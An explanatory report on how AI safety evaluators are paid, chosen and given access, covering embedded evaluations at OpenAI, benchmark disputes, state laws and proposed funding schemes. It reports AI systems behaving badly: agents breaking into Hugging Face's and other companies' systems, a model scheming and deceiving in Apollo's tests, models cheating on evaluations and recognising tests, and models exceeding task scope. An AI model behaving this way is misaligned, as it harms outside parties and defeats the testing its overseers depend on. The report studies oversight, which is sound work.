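The agent's everyday errors resemble electrical faults in that the bank can usually trace them and, like an insurer, pays for them. A developer-paid evaluator might therefore be reasonably reliable on such errors if several large buyers compared their records and stopped accepting its certificates when models it had certified kept failing. Leaks and misuse by criminals are more like spam and car exhaust.

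| Market | Who bears the loss from a wrong pass | How the mistake comes to light |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical goods | Users and their insurers | Fires and shocks, often traceable to a product |
| Ships | Owners, crews, insurers and coastal residents | Sinkings, and inspections in port |
| Corporate bonds | Investors | Defaults, sometimes years later |
| Websites | Visitors | Junk mail and spyware, hard to trace |
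| Vehicle emissions | The public | Hardly ever for a single car |
| AI agent, everyday errors | The bank and its customers | Complaints and the bank's own records |
| AI agent, data leaks | Mostly the bank's customers | Perhaps never |
| AI model, criminal misuse | Outsiders, such as a hospital | An attack, if investigators can link it to the model |

Testing AI is also less straightforward than testing a toaster. Engineers have had generations to agree on how an appliance should fail safely, whereas people still disagree about what some tests of AI behaviour measure. Unlike an AI model, a toaster that passes stays the same for years. UL also depends less on any one client than an AI evaluator does, because it works with thousands of manufacturers.

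Insurers could play a similar role in AI, but only for losses they have to cover. If a hospital cannot recover anything from the developer after a cyberattack, the developer's insurer has no reason to care whether the model helped the attacker. Liability would give the insurer that reason, but the insurer would also need enough records of past accidents to tell a strict evaluator from a lenient one.

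Outsiders can test AI models more easily than ships or implants, because they can use a public model through an ordinary account. SiteAdvisor tested hundreds of thousands of websites without asking their owners. Outside testers could similarly compare certified AI models with uncertified ones, as Edelman did with websites, to see whether the certified models are safer. The developer might close their accounts, but if evaluators published which version of each model they had passed, even a small group of outside testers could catch some of the evaluators' mistakes.

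## How AI evaluators are paid, chosen and given access

Anybody with an account can test an AI model that is already on sale. But an evaluator needs the developer's permission to test a model before release or to learn how it was trained. This gives developers a good deal of influence even over evaluators they don't pay.

### Fees, donations and other business

Donations fund METR. In August 2026, it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months (CNBC, 2026), compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* labels each assessment as a partnership or as one without company involvement. METR tested the Chinese company DeepSeek's models, which anyone can download, without the company's help, while the assessments of GPT and Claude models on the same list were partnerships.

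METR still depends on developers to give it access voluntarily, so it has to stay on good terms with them, as the former METR researcher Lawrence Chan points out in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Its donations may also depend on access, since donors presumably support METR partly because it sees things that other outsiders can't.

Anthropic pays one of its evaluators directly. In September 2026 it announced that staff from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, would work inside the company to test its safeguards and whether its models behave in line with human values. According to CNBC, Anthropic said it was paying because the work was urgent, and that funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources. NPR found that Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's products to businesses, and that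 the two companies did not address the possible conflict in their press releases. Anthropic could withdraw this business as well as the evaluation work, just as Enron could have withdrawn both its consulting and its audit work from Andersen.

Taxpayers fund the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Developers let both test models before release, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) points out that a company has no obligation to listen to their findings.

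The table gives the main arrangements as of November 2026. "Unclear" marks terms that the main public accounts leave open.

| Evaluator | Who pays | Who chooses it | What it can see | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Donors; developers give free model use | The developer, except for tests of released models | Anything from one model to weeks of internal data | METR writes the report; developers review it and can redact |
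| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Unclear | OpenAI | Agreed models, data and staff, for four months | Apollo writes two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential material |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | Unclear | OpenAI | Selected models, alignment tests and staff, for six weeks | Transluce, but not for results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | Unclear | OpenAI | The inner workings of models in training | Goodfire will publish some findings; OpenAI can redact |
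| UK AISI | British government | Developers agree voluntarily | Versions of a model before release | Unclear |
| US CAISI | US government | Developers agree voluntarily | Versions of a model before release | Unclear |
| Accenture, at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | "Employee-like" access | Unclear |

### Four days instead of twenty

Time is the easiest part of access to measure. AEF-1, a standard from an industry group called the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations and advises that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Several evaluators have adopted the standard voluntarily. They answer a list of questions about the conditions they worked under and their conflicts of interest.

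SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, disclosed under the standard that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days with the Astra model before release. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit that time, but got only four. This was slightly shorter than usual. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists two weeks for METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 and eight days for SecureBio's evaluation of GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Anthropic gave the UK institute an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before launch.

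Evaluators cannot always make full use of the days they get. Some told Axios that they share a single connection to the model with other testers and quickly reach its usage limit.

Suppose the bank's evaluator can run 15,000 conversations a day. In 20 days it could complete the trial of 300,000 conversations that led the developer to choose an *e* of about 0.4. In four days it could run only 60,000, and a model that makes a serious error once in 100,000 conversations would have about a 55% chance of making none. With a trial that short, the developer would have no reason to invest in safety. Shortening the test would weaken a targeted search for failures less, though it is hard to say how much less.

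The standard's questions about conflicts of interest are useful because the ties can be personal as well as financial. But disclosing a conflict doesn't remove it. Recusal is stricter because it keeps the conflicted person off the work, but a voluntary standard can do little to make an unwilling evaluator recuse anyone. It also can't make a developer wait 20 days. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies have "all the bargaining power". If an evaluator refuses a four-day test, the model may go untested by outsiders, so the most the evaluator can usually do is accept the four days and publish how long it had.

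### The Hugging Face review

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a software company. OpenAI then let three outsiders examine its internal records of the incident. Two worked for METR and the third was Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, although CNBC calls the third person a contractor. METR took no payment from OpenAI and lists the investigation as a partnership. It published the findings on 26 August.

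The reviewers at first had two days on site. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They had so much material to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment and reliability they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident, hard to understand or missing key details.

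The review still gave the public a good deal of information that it would otherwise have had to get from OpenAI. But the review's weaknesses had little to do with money, and a fee from OpenAI would have made the reviewers less credible. They would probably have been more accurate if they had spent another month on site.

METR had a better arrangement with Anthropic later in the year. It studied about 11 weeks of internal data and interviewed staff to find out whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It concluded that the ability of Anthropic's models to do well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as it had been a year earlier. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that Anthropic's redactions limited how METR could present its more detailed estimates. Anthropic was about to go public, so it had commercial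 reasons to care about the wording.

### From pledge to dismissals

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of advanced models and committed to embedding evaluators inside the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same and spoke of "employee-like access".

Ten days later OpenAI published the four areas it wanted outsiders to assess and seven principles for their work. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one of the principles gives OpenAI time to fix problems before an evaluator publishes them. Computer security researchers generally accept such delays, because publishing a flaw before it is fixed helps attackers. The delay could still mislead the bank if the evaluator's report covered only the repaired model. A developer whose models always needed last-minute repairs would then look the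 same as one whose models never did.

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face review. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired because of how he had communicated with METR. He added that OpenAI gave no details and put nothing in writing, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni wrote that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking company secrets, which he denied.

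OpenAI says the three employees it fired violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). It denies firing anyone for raising safety concerns. It also says the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

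Outsiders can't settle the dispute from these statements. Even if OpenAI had good grounds, the dismissals could make evaluators' work harder, because staff who fear for their jobs will tell an evaluator less. An evaluator who doesn't hear staff talk informally about a failed safeguard may not know what to ask for. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders.

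### OpenAI's November terms

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and observing cooling-off periods.

Apollo's terms are the most detailed. Six of its staff will spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the controls on them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI will give them code, training data, records of the models' reasoning during training, and access to earlier versions of the models. OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but UA.News's *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that it agreed not to withhold anything merely because it looks bad.

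Apollo can talk only to employees whom OpenAI has approved, though it can suggest others. If an unapproved employee approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance. Apollo can publish what it learns from an approved employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can reveal the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

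That last right is valuable because a reader who knows that Apollo asked for confirmation and didn't get it can treat the refusal as a bad sign. But OpenAI may have refused in order to protect a trade secret, and if it refuses often enough for that reason, readers will stop drawing any conclusion from its refusals.

OpenAI gave METR a narrower task than METR had proposed. In October, METR proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour and argued that outside researchers would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. The first assessment covers only one training run, although that run is OpenAI's largest using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. METR can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this is less than METR outlined. The two have provisionally agreed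 to a second assessment, of the systems that monitor models for misbehaviour, but have not agreed on what it will cover.

Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests. If both sides agree to continue, it will return for about eight weeks in early 2027 to learn how test results influence decisions to release a model. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Its role is therefore closer to that of a contractor helping to build safer models than to that of an evaluator reporting to buyers.

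Several critics thought the terms broke Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the four could read Slack, where staff discuss their work. Korbak called the September promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI was quietly walking back. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

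The critics are right about the wording, because employees are not usually limited to a list of approved colleagues or denied access to company messages. Still, outsiders have more access than they used to. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it gave outside evaluators early versions of its o3 model and the final candidates for release. In 2026 OpenAI is also offering source code, training data and monitoring records.

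A more serious gap is that none of the four assessments will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, as thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Only such a review could hold the developer to a minimum standard of effort on safety.

### Approval and redaction

A developer can influence a report after the evaluator has finished the work. METR (2026) disclosed at the top of its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that it worked under a standard confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had required review and approval of the post. The teams may have changed nothing important, but readers can't compare the published version with the draft, and the communications team's job is to protect the company's reputation.

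METR dealt with the problem differently in a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The four companies controlled which private facts METR could reveal, but METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) opens with a statement that, except where noted, no company's redactions removed anything important to the conclusions. The statement at least puts METR's reputation behind that claim without revealing the companies' trade secrets.

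### Two benchmarks

Benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare models, have had similar problems. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems created by the research institute Epoch AI. Epoch AI revealed the funding only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, while earlier models had solved no more than about 2%. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known that OpenAI was involved.

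OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them, and that a separate set would remain hidden from the company. Epoch's leaders later admitted that they should have been more open with the mathematicians. The released version of o3 scored only about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. OpenAI had announced a different version in December that used more computing power, and Epoch had since changed the problem set, so the low score doesn't show that OpenAI had trained on the answers.

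Without the disclosure, a reader who saw the 25% score in December could not have known that the company whose model was tested had paid for the test and could see most of the answers. The funding alone was not the problem, since someone has to pay for hard tests and developers have the most money.

Chatbot Arena ranks models by asking people to choose between two anonymous answers. Meta privately tested 27 model variants there before it released Llama 4. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Shivalika Singh and colleagues criticised the Arena for letting a few large companies test many variants and publish only the scores they liked.

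Besides picking the luckiest score, Meta advertised a variant that it had tuned for conversation and did not release. That variant had reached second place, while the version that people could download later ranked 32nd. The Arena's operators said Meta should have made the difference clearer, and they changed their rules. They defended private testing in general, arguing that any developer could submit as many models as it liked. Unlimited private testing may be fair to developers, but it doesn't help a buyer who sees one score and doesn't know that there were 26 others.

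The voters were honest, and they didn't know which model they were judging. Meta got a misleading result by choosing which model to submit and which score to publish.

### What developers did after outside findings

Developers have sometimes fixed what evaluators found. In 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that together could have let an attacker take control of a user's session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The UK institute later found a failure in the safeguards of GPT-5.5, and OpenAI reported fixing that too. But according to Transformer, the institute could not verify that the final version's safeguards worked, so buyers had to rely on OpenAI's own report of the fix.

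Outsiders can also improve a developer's own tests. Before releasing its open model gpt-oss, OpenAI asked outside experts to review how it had estimated the worst that someone could do with the model. The reviewers found gaps that mattered to the decision to release the model, and OpenAI says it addressed them.

Another case shows how hard it is to assign credit. In 2025, Apollo tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and advised against releasing it, because it schemed and deceived more than earlier models had. Anthropic released a later version, in which it believed it had largely fixed the problem. It also reported that Apollo's findings mostly matched what its own staff had already seen in the early version, so the outside test may have sped up the fix or made no difference.

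Developers' own tests led to some of the most expensive decisions, whereas the outside findings above mostly led to repairs. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* mentions that OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after finding in internal tests that it didn't reliably stay within the scope of its tasks. Earlier, OpenAI had paused internal access to a model built for long tasks when it behaved in ways that the existing tests had missed. The company wrote new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited access.

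The published findings do not show that outside evaluators matter less, because OpenAI's staff worked with these models for far longer than SecureBio's four days. A developer may also be stricter with itself if it expects outsiders to find what it misses, and that effect would not appear in a list of findings.

### Why the cases can't show an effect on investment

The theory predicts that a developer will spend more on safety before a test if it expects the result to affect its income. But a developer could repair every flaw that evaluators report after a test and still spend less on safety overall. For example, if it employs ten engineers to look for weaknesses in its safeguards and a government institute offers to look for free, the developer could move five of the engineers to other work and still publicize how quickly it fixes what the institute finds.

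The published cases are also a poor sample. They come mainly from developers that invited the evaluators, could often review the reports and had an interest in showing that they responded promptly. Findings that a developer ignored are less likely to become public. A developer that acted on four of ten findings and wrote about only those four would appear to have acted on every finding.

Other events may also have contributed to OpenAI's November agreements, which must have taken some staff time. The agreements followed an outside review, but also a break-in that made headlines, an Anthropic researcher's widely reported resignation, the rival company's pledge and a voluntary accord at the White House. The few leading developers were all under similar pressure at the same time, so there is no unaffected group of companies for comparison.

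Outsiders also can't observe the investment itself. In Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, the columnist describes asking the leading developers how many people work on safety. They declined to give figures. Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, then searched public profiles and counted 373 safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or a little over 3%. Three of the companies objected that the count was too low but didn't provide their own. A count made this way could rise if a company hired safety researchers or if it only changed some job titles.

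A better study would need data on yearly safety budgets and variation in evaluation that the developers hadn't chosen, such as random assignment of thorough reviews. It would also have to track buyers' decisions. No developer in these cases reported that a customer had paid more, or signed a contract, because of an evaluator's finding.

### How a test can pass an unsafe model

Buyers have reason to be cautious about paying for a model because it passed an evaluation, even if the evaluator is honest and had enough time. Many tests are becoming too easy. METR estimates how long a software task, measured in human working time, a model can complete. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The interval was so wide because the model had solved some of the hardest problems in the set (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).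 If Anthropic had promised the bank extra safeguards for any model that could complete tasks that take a person 24 hours, this result wouldn't have settled whether the promise applied.

Harder tests are expensive. The evaluation company EquiStamp told Axios that a tougher version of a popular cybersecurity test would require unpublished software vulnerabilities, which cost $50,000 to $100,000 each. Twenty would cost $1 million to $2 million, and the test would lose much of its value once the vulnerabilities became public.

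Models also cheat on evaluations, and METR found that its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it detected and counted cheating. Counting a task as a success when the model used a forbidden shortcut could exaggerate its skill, while counting it as a failure could hide how resourceful the model is. Neither result measures how the agent would treat the bank's accounts.

Another problem with behaviour tests is that some models can detect them. Forkast reports that Apollo found signs of this awareness in 41.1% of samples from Astra when the model was reasoning at length. Suppose an unsafe model recognises 41% of tests and passes all of those by behaving well, but passes only 20% of the rest. Its overall chance of passing is then about 53%, which is too high to sustain any investment in safety by the bank's developer.

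That calculation is too pessimistic if the evaluator runs many different scenarios. If each of ten scenarios would expose an unsafe model unless it recognised the test, and the model recognises each test independently, it would almost never recognise all ten. But if the scenarios share a giveaway, such as an obviously invented company, the model may recognise all of them or none, and running more won't help. A model can also recognise a test without changing its behaviour, so the 41.1% is not a rate of deception.

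Testing at the wrong time can also let an unsafe model through. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing only the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Testing the model alone would also miss risks that depend on how the company monitors its models and responds to warnings.

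Records of ordinary use could help with several of these problems, since real work gives a model fewer signs that it is being tested. Apollo will look for attempts at subversion by models that OpenAI uses internally, but only for the models and periods that OpenAI has agreed to.

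## Laws and proposals that change who pays and who chooses

A legislature could choose AI evaluators itself, make developers pay into a common fund, or punish a developer whose model fails. Most laws passed so far only require audits or license auditors, and they let the audited company choose which auditor to hire.

### Audits that companies already have to buy

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that screen job applicants with automated tools to have the tools audited every year for race and sex bias, and to publish a summary. The employer or the tool's vendor hires the auditor, who must have no other financial interest in either company. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a low one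 and keep using the tool, though it may still face a discrimination suit.

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students check 391 employers and found that only 18 had posted an audit. The others had not necessarily broken the law, because it covers only tools that weigh heavily in the decision, and each employer judges whether its tool does. Nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8, a common threshold for spotting discrimination. This may be because most hiring tools are fair, but employers with bad ratios could also have decided that the law did not apply to their tools and published nothing.

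The city did little to find out which explanation was right. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city's enforcement department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations. The fine for a first violation is at most $500.

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for a yearly audit of whether they comply with the act, and the European Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for breaches. Platforms choose their auditors, but the fee cannot depend on the result, and no firm can audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. In the first round of audits, published in late 2024, Google and Meta used EY, TikTok used KPMG and X used FTI Consulting.

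Those reports did identify failures, so the auditors were not approving everything their clients did. But some auditors gave no conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating, the duties readers had most reason to ask about. A platform must publish the report and explain any recommendation it rejects, so it cannot hide a bad result as easily as a New York employer can. Whether the audits made platforms spend more on safety is unknown, because every large platform became subject to them at about the same time.

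### Illinois makes developers hire an auditor

Illinois passed the first US law requiring outside audits of AI developers, SB 315, in July 2026. It applies to companies that build the most capable models and earned more than $500 million in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The yearly audits begin in 2028. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explains that the developer hires the auditor, who cannot have any financial interest in the developer beyond a fee that does not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted versions of documents the developer publishes, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

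The Illinois General Assembly also limited the developer's control over publication. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and list the people who did the audit and any conflicts of interest. It may remove trade secrets and security details but must describe and justify what it removed. A developer could still sound out several auditors before hiring one, but after that it cannot hide a failed audit and try another auditor.

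The audit checks whether the developer has met its duties under the law, which include following its own published safety framework. The fine for breaking the framework is up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Suppose a developer has promised to give outside testers 20 days with each model, and the delay would cost it $5 million in sales. If it skips the testing and pays the full fine for a first violation, it is $4 million better off. It could also avoid the fine by never making the promise, so auditing a company against its own promises gives it some reason to promise less as well as some reason to keep the promises it makes.

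The dispute over OpenAI's dismissals highlights a gap in the law's protection for employees. The law bars a developer from retaliating against certain employees who report a serious danger or a violation to state officials, federal authorities or managers with power to act, but it does not cover reports to the outside auditor. An employee fired for telling the auditor about a failed safeguard might have to rely on some other law.

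The bank also could not rely on an Illinois audit to rule out an agent that leaks account details, because the law concerns catastrophic risk.

### What happened to California's liability shield

California's SB 813 once offered developers a large reward for getting certified. Under the 2025 version, the state's attorney general would have designated private certifiers. In an injury lawsuit, the court would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if one of these certifiers had approved the model, according to the version history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The plaintiff could have tried to rebut the presumption. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom, the group that campaigns for IVOs, as the bill's source.

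The governor signed the bill on 9 September 2026, although an August essay, AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, had reported that it failed. The essay was right about the part that mattered most to developers, because the signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no longer contains the presumption of reasonable care. In a lawsuit, an audit that follows the state's standards is now "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

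Dropping the liability shield probably helped safety. Suppose a developer owes outsiders 25 whenever it releases an unsafe model, and a certificate cancels the debt. With a false-pass rate of 0.2, one unsafe model in five escapes the payment, so liability adds 20 to the developer's reward for making its model safe, instead of 25. At a false-pass rate of 0.65, the rate for auditors in Gujarat under the old system, it adds less than 9. In this example, a developer with a safe model gains nothing from the shield because it owes nothing anyway. The shield would appeal most to developers that expected a lenient evaluator to pass an unsafe model.

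That is harsher than the actual bill, since a presumption is weaker than immunity and careful developers also get sued. Supporters could reply that few developers would volunteer without a reward. But legal protection rewards safety only if the test is good, and the certifiers would have started work before anybody knew how good their tests were.

SB 813 has been reduced to a voluntary scheme, in which no developer has to hire an independent verification organization (IVO). A state agency must publish criteria for designating IVOs by January 2028. It must also set up procedures for suspending IVOs that have conflicts of interest or fail to follow proper standards. An IVO may charge a market rate to the company it assesses, but the fee cannot depend on the result.

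A companion law, AB 1405, regulates people who audit companies' compliance with California's AI laws. From 2029 these auditors must register with the state, which will take reports of misconduct and can remove auditors from the register, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The signed version only bans seeking or accepting such a job during the audit. De Chiara and Schwarz argue that firms can reward leniency with later jobs, so this change weakens the law. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reported an official estimate that the register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year under an earlier version of the bill.

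### The other rules side by side

In May 2026, Connecticut enacted a pilot program that lets a state department approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs). If someone sues a company that an IVO has certified, the certificate gives the company some help but not immunity.

In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to undergo an assessment every six months by evaluators licensed through the Department of Commerce. Kalkar and colleagues note that an earlier federal draft would have protected IVOs from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. Evaluators would not have been liable for carelessness, which would have made them less accountable than ship classification societies.

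In 2025, the European Union published a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign agree to have independent evaluators test the models that pose the most serious risks. They can skip this testing if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if they have searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one, so a shortage of evaluators weakens the requirement.

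The White House accord of September 2026 is the loosest of these arrangements, because no court can enforce its signatories' promise.

| Rule | Is evaluation required? | Who selects the evaluator? | Who pays? | What does a pass earn? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Yes, for covered hiring tools | Employer or vendor | Employer or vendor | There is no pass mark; the audit permits use of the tool |
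| EU Digital Services Act | Yes, yearly | Platform | Platform | Evidence of compliance |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, yearly from 2028 | Developer | Developer | Evidence of compliance |
| California SB 813 | No | Developer, if it wants an assessment | Usually the developer | Evidence in a lawsuit |
| California AB 1405 | No; it regulates auditors | Audited company | Audited company | Nothing in itself |
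| Connecticut pilot | No | Company, from an approved list | Company | Some help in a lawsuit |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Yes, twice a year | Developer, from licensed evaluators | Developer | Evidence of compliance |
| EU code of practice | For signatories, with exceptions | Developer | Not specified | Help in showing compliance with the AI Act |
| White House accord | Promised, but not enforceable | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

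None of these rules clearly lets anyone but the company being evaluated choose the evaluator. Several ban fees that depend on the result, but an evaluator may still be lenient to win next year's contract.

Audits and assessments would also be too infrequent to keep up with new models. Kalkar and colleagues cite an average of about two months between a leading developer's model releases. At that pace, the developer would release six models between Illinois audits and three between assessments under the FRONTIER Act.

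### Licensed evaluators that compete

The idea behind IVOs comes largely from Gillian Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they proposed that governments decide what outcomes they want, such as an acceptable level of risk, and license private regulators to achieve them. Developers would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators. Competition would push the regulators to find better and cheaper methods, and a regulator that missed the government's targets would lose its licence.

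One advantage of this model is that legislators don't have to write technical rules that will be out of date within a year. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, add that a legal requirement would create a profession outside the AI companies, and that insurers could use its assessments. Both advocate the model, and Andrew Freedman runs Fathom. They point out that Anthropic's models broke into three outside companies months before Anthropic noticed. An evaluator visiting twice a year might not have noticed sooner, but if Anthropic had been required to disclose such incidents, the public would not have had to depend on its willingness to report them.

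One objection to licensing evaluators is that they would still compete to please whoever hires them. Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, expects licensed evaluators to meet the government's minimum rules and otherwise compete on speed and cost. Credit rating agencies also had government recognition, yet banks took their mortgage securities to whichever agency would give the top rating.

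The threat of losing a licence might prevent this if the loss were large enough and the threat credible. Suppose six developers are divided equally among three evaluators, and each client is worth 50 to its evaluator in future profits. Each evaluator then has just two clients to lose along with its licence, so it will be honest only if the government has more than a 50% chance of discovering a false pass.

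If each evaluator had to deposit 400 and lost it along with its licence, that threshold would fall to 10%. But a government with only three evaluators may hesitate to close one. Scholl notes that governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few would be left, and that FTX's accountants were fined only $745,000. The government could take part of a large deposit without putting the evaluator out of business. But requiring a large deposit would keep out small nonprofits, which might be the evaluators least interested in pleasing developers.

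### A fund that hires the evaluator

Evaluators paid from a common fund have to please whoever runs the fund rather than the companies they evaluate. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) proposed that leading developers each contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on AI, which they estimated at $10 million to $50 million per company. A nonprofit would run the fund, choose the evaluators and rotate them. Six companies would provide $60 million to $300 million, which is large compared with METR's recent fundraising. But the plan would start with money from the industry's own Frontier Model Forum, and contributions would be voluntary, so a company that disliked its evaluator could stop paying.

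Kalkar and colleagues would make payment compulsory. In their design, one body decides which evaluators are qualified, and a separately governed administrator collects the fees and assigns the work. Evaluators bid by submitting a plan of what they will test and what evidence they need. A developer can object to an evaluator that has a conflict of interest or lacks the right skills, but it cannot pick a replacement. The administrator pays evaluators for completing agreed stages of the work, so they earn no more for giving a pass or for finding more faults.

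Two details address problems that a fund alone would not solve. An evaluator is allowed to report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a developer cannot pass by withholding documents. The fund also keeps a reserve for repeat tests, which neither the developer nor the first evaluator can block.

Scholl argues that assigning evaluators at random would end the competition that is supposed to improve their methods. Part of the answer is that evaluators could compete for the administrator's approval instead of the developer's. If the administrator gave most weight to how well an evaluator's past findings had held up, evaluators would gain work by being strict. Choosing at random among the good bidders would still make it harder for a developer to predict its next evaluator and win its favor in advance.

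The precedents for the fund are inexact. Public companies in the United States pay a compulsory fee for the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors' work. Because the companies still hire and pay their own auditors, this is a precedent for funding checks on evaluators but not for assigning them. Drug companies pay fees that support the US regulator's reviews, but a government agency makes the decision, and the companies run the clinical trials. The closest precedent is in Britain, where the financial regulator can appoint an outside expert to review a firm at the firm's expense. Gujarat's audit trial is better evidence for the fund than any of these, although the researchers ran the pool themselves and did so for only two years.

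In Illinois, large developers must already each pay a share of the state's cost of administering SB 315. A later law could fund the audits in the same way.

Deciding who would run the fund is harder, because whoever appoints the administrator could use the choice of evaluator to go easy on a favoured company or punish an unpopular one. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that it may be wise to keep the body that designates evaluators outside government, partly to protect it from political shifts and salary limits. They would still want a publicly accountable body to approve the fund's budget and fees, so some political influence would remain. Scholl doubts that any such arrangement can keep facts out of politics, and gives the example of vaccines, where settled facts became political anyway.

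Expertise is the more immediate constraint. Many qualified evaluators have worked for the leading developers or mix with their staff. An administrator with three competent bidders, two of whom have conflicts of interest, has no real choice. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that most of the bodies their system needs do not exist yet or have no authority over AI. All four are affiliated with the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, so they may be more inclined than most to think evaluation is worth the expense.

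### Insurers with their own money at stake

Unlike an ordinary evaluator, an insurer pays when its assessment is wrong, so it has a reason to care about safety. The essay in AI Frontiers, republished by the Institute for Law and AI, recommends compulsory liability insurance in place of evaluators that developers hire. A developer could still shop for a lenient insurer, but that insurer would lose money on the policy.

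Insurance can also give developers a reason to prevent harm to outsiders. Suppose again that an unsafe model costs outsiders 25 and that the developer has to compensate them. An insurer that can judge *e* would charge 25 × (1 − *e*) for full cover. Each percentage point of safety then saves the developer 0.25 in premiums, before any accident happens. If the policy covers losses only up to 10, the saving falls to 0.1, and the insurer has less reason to find out how safe the model is.

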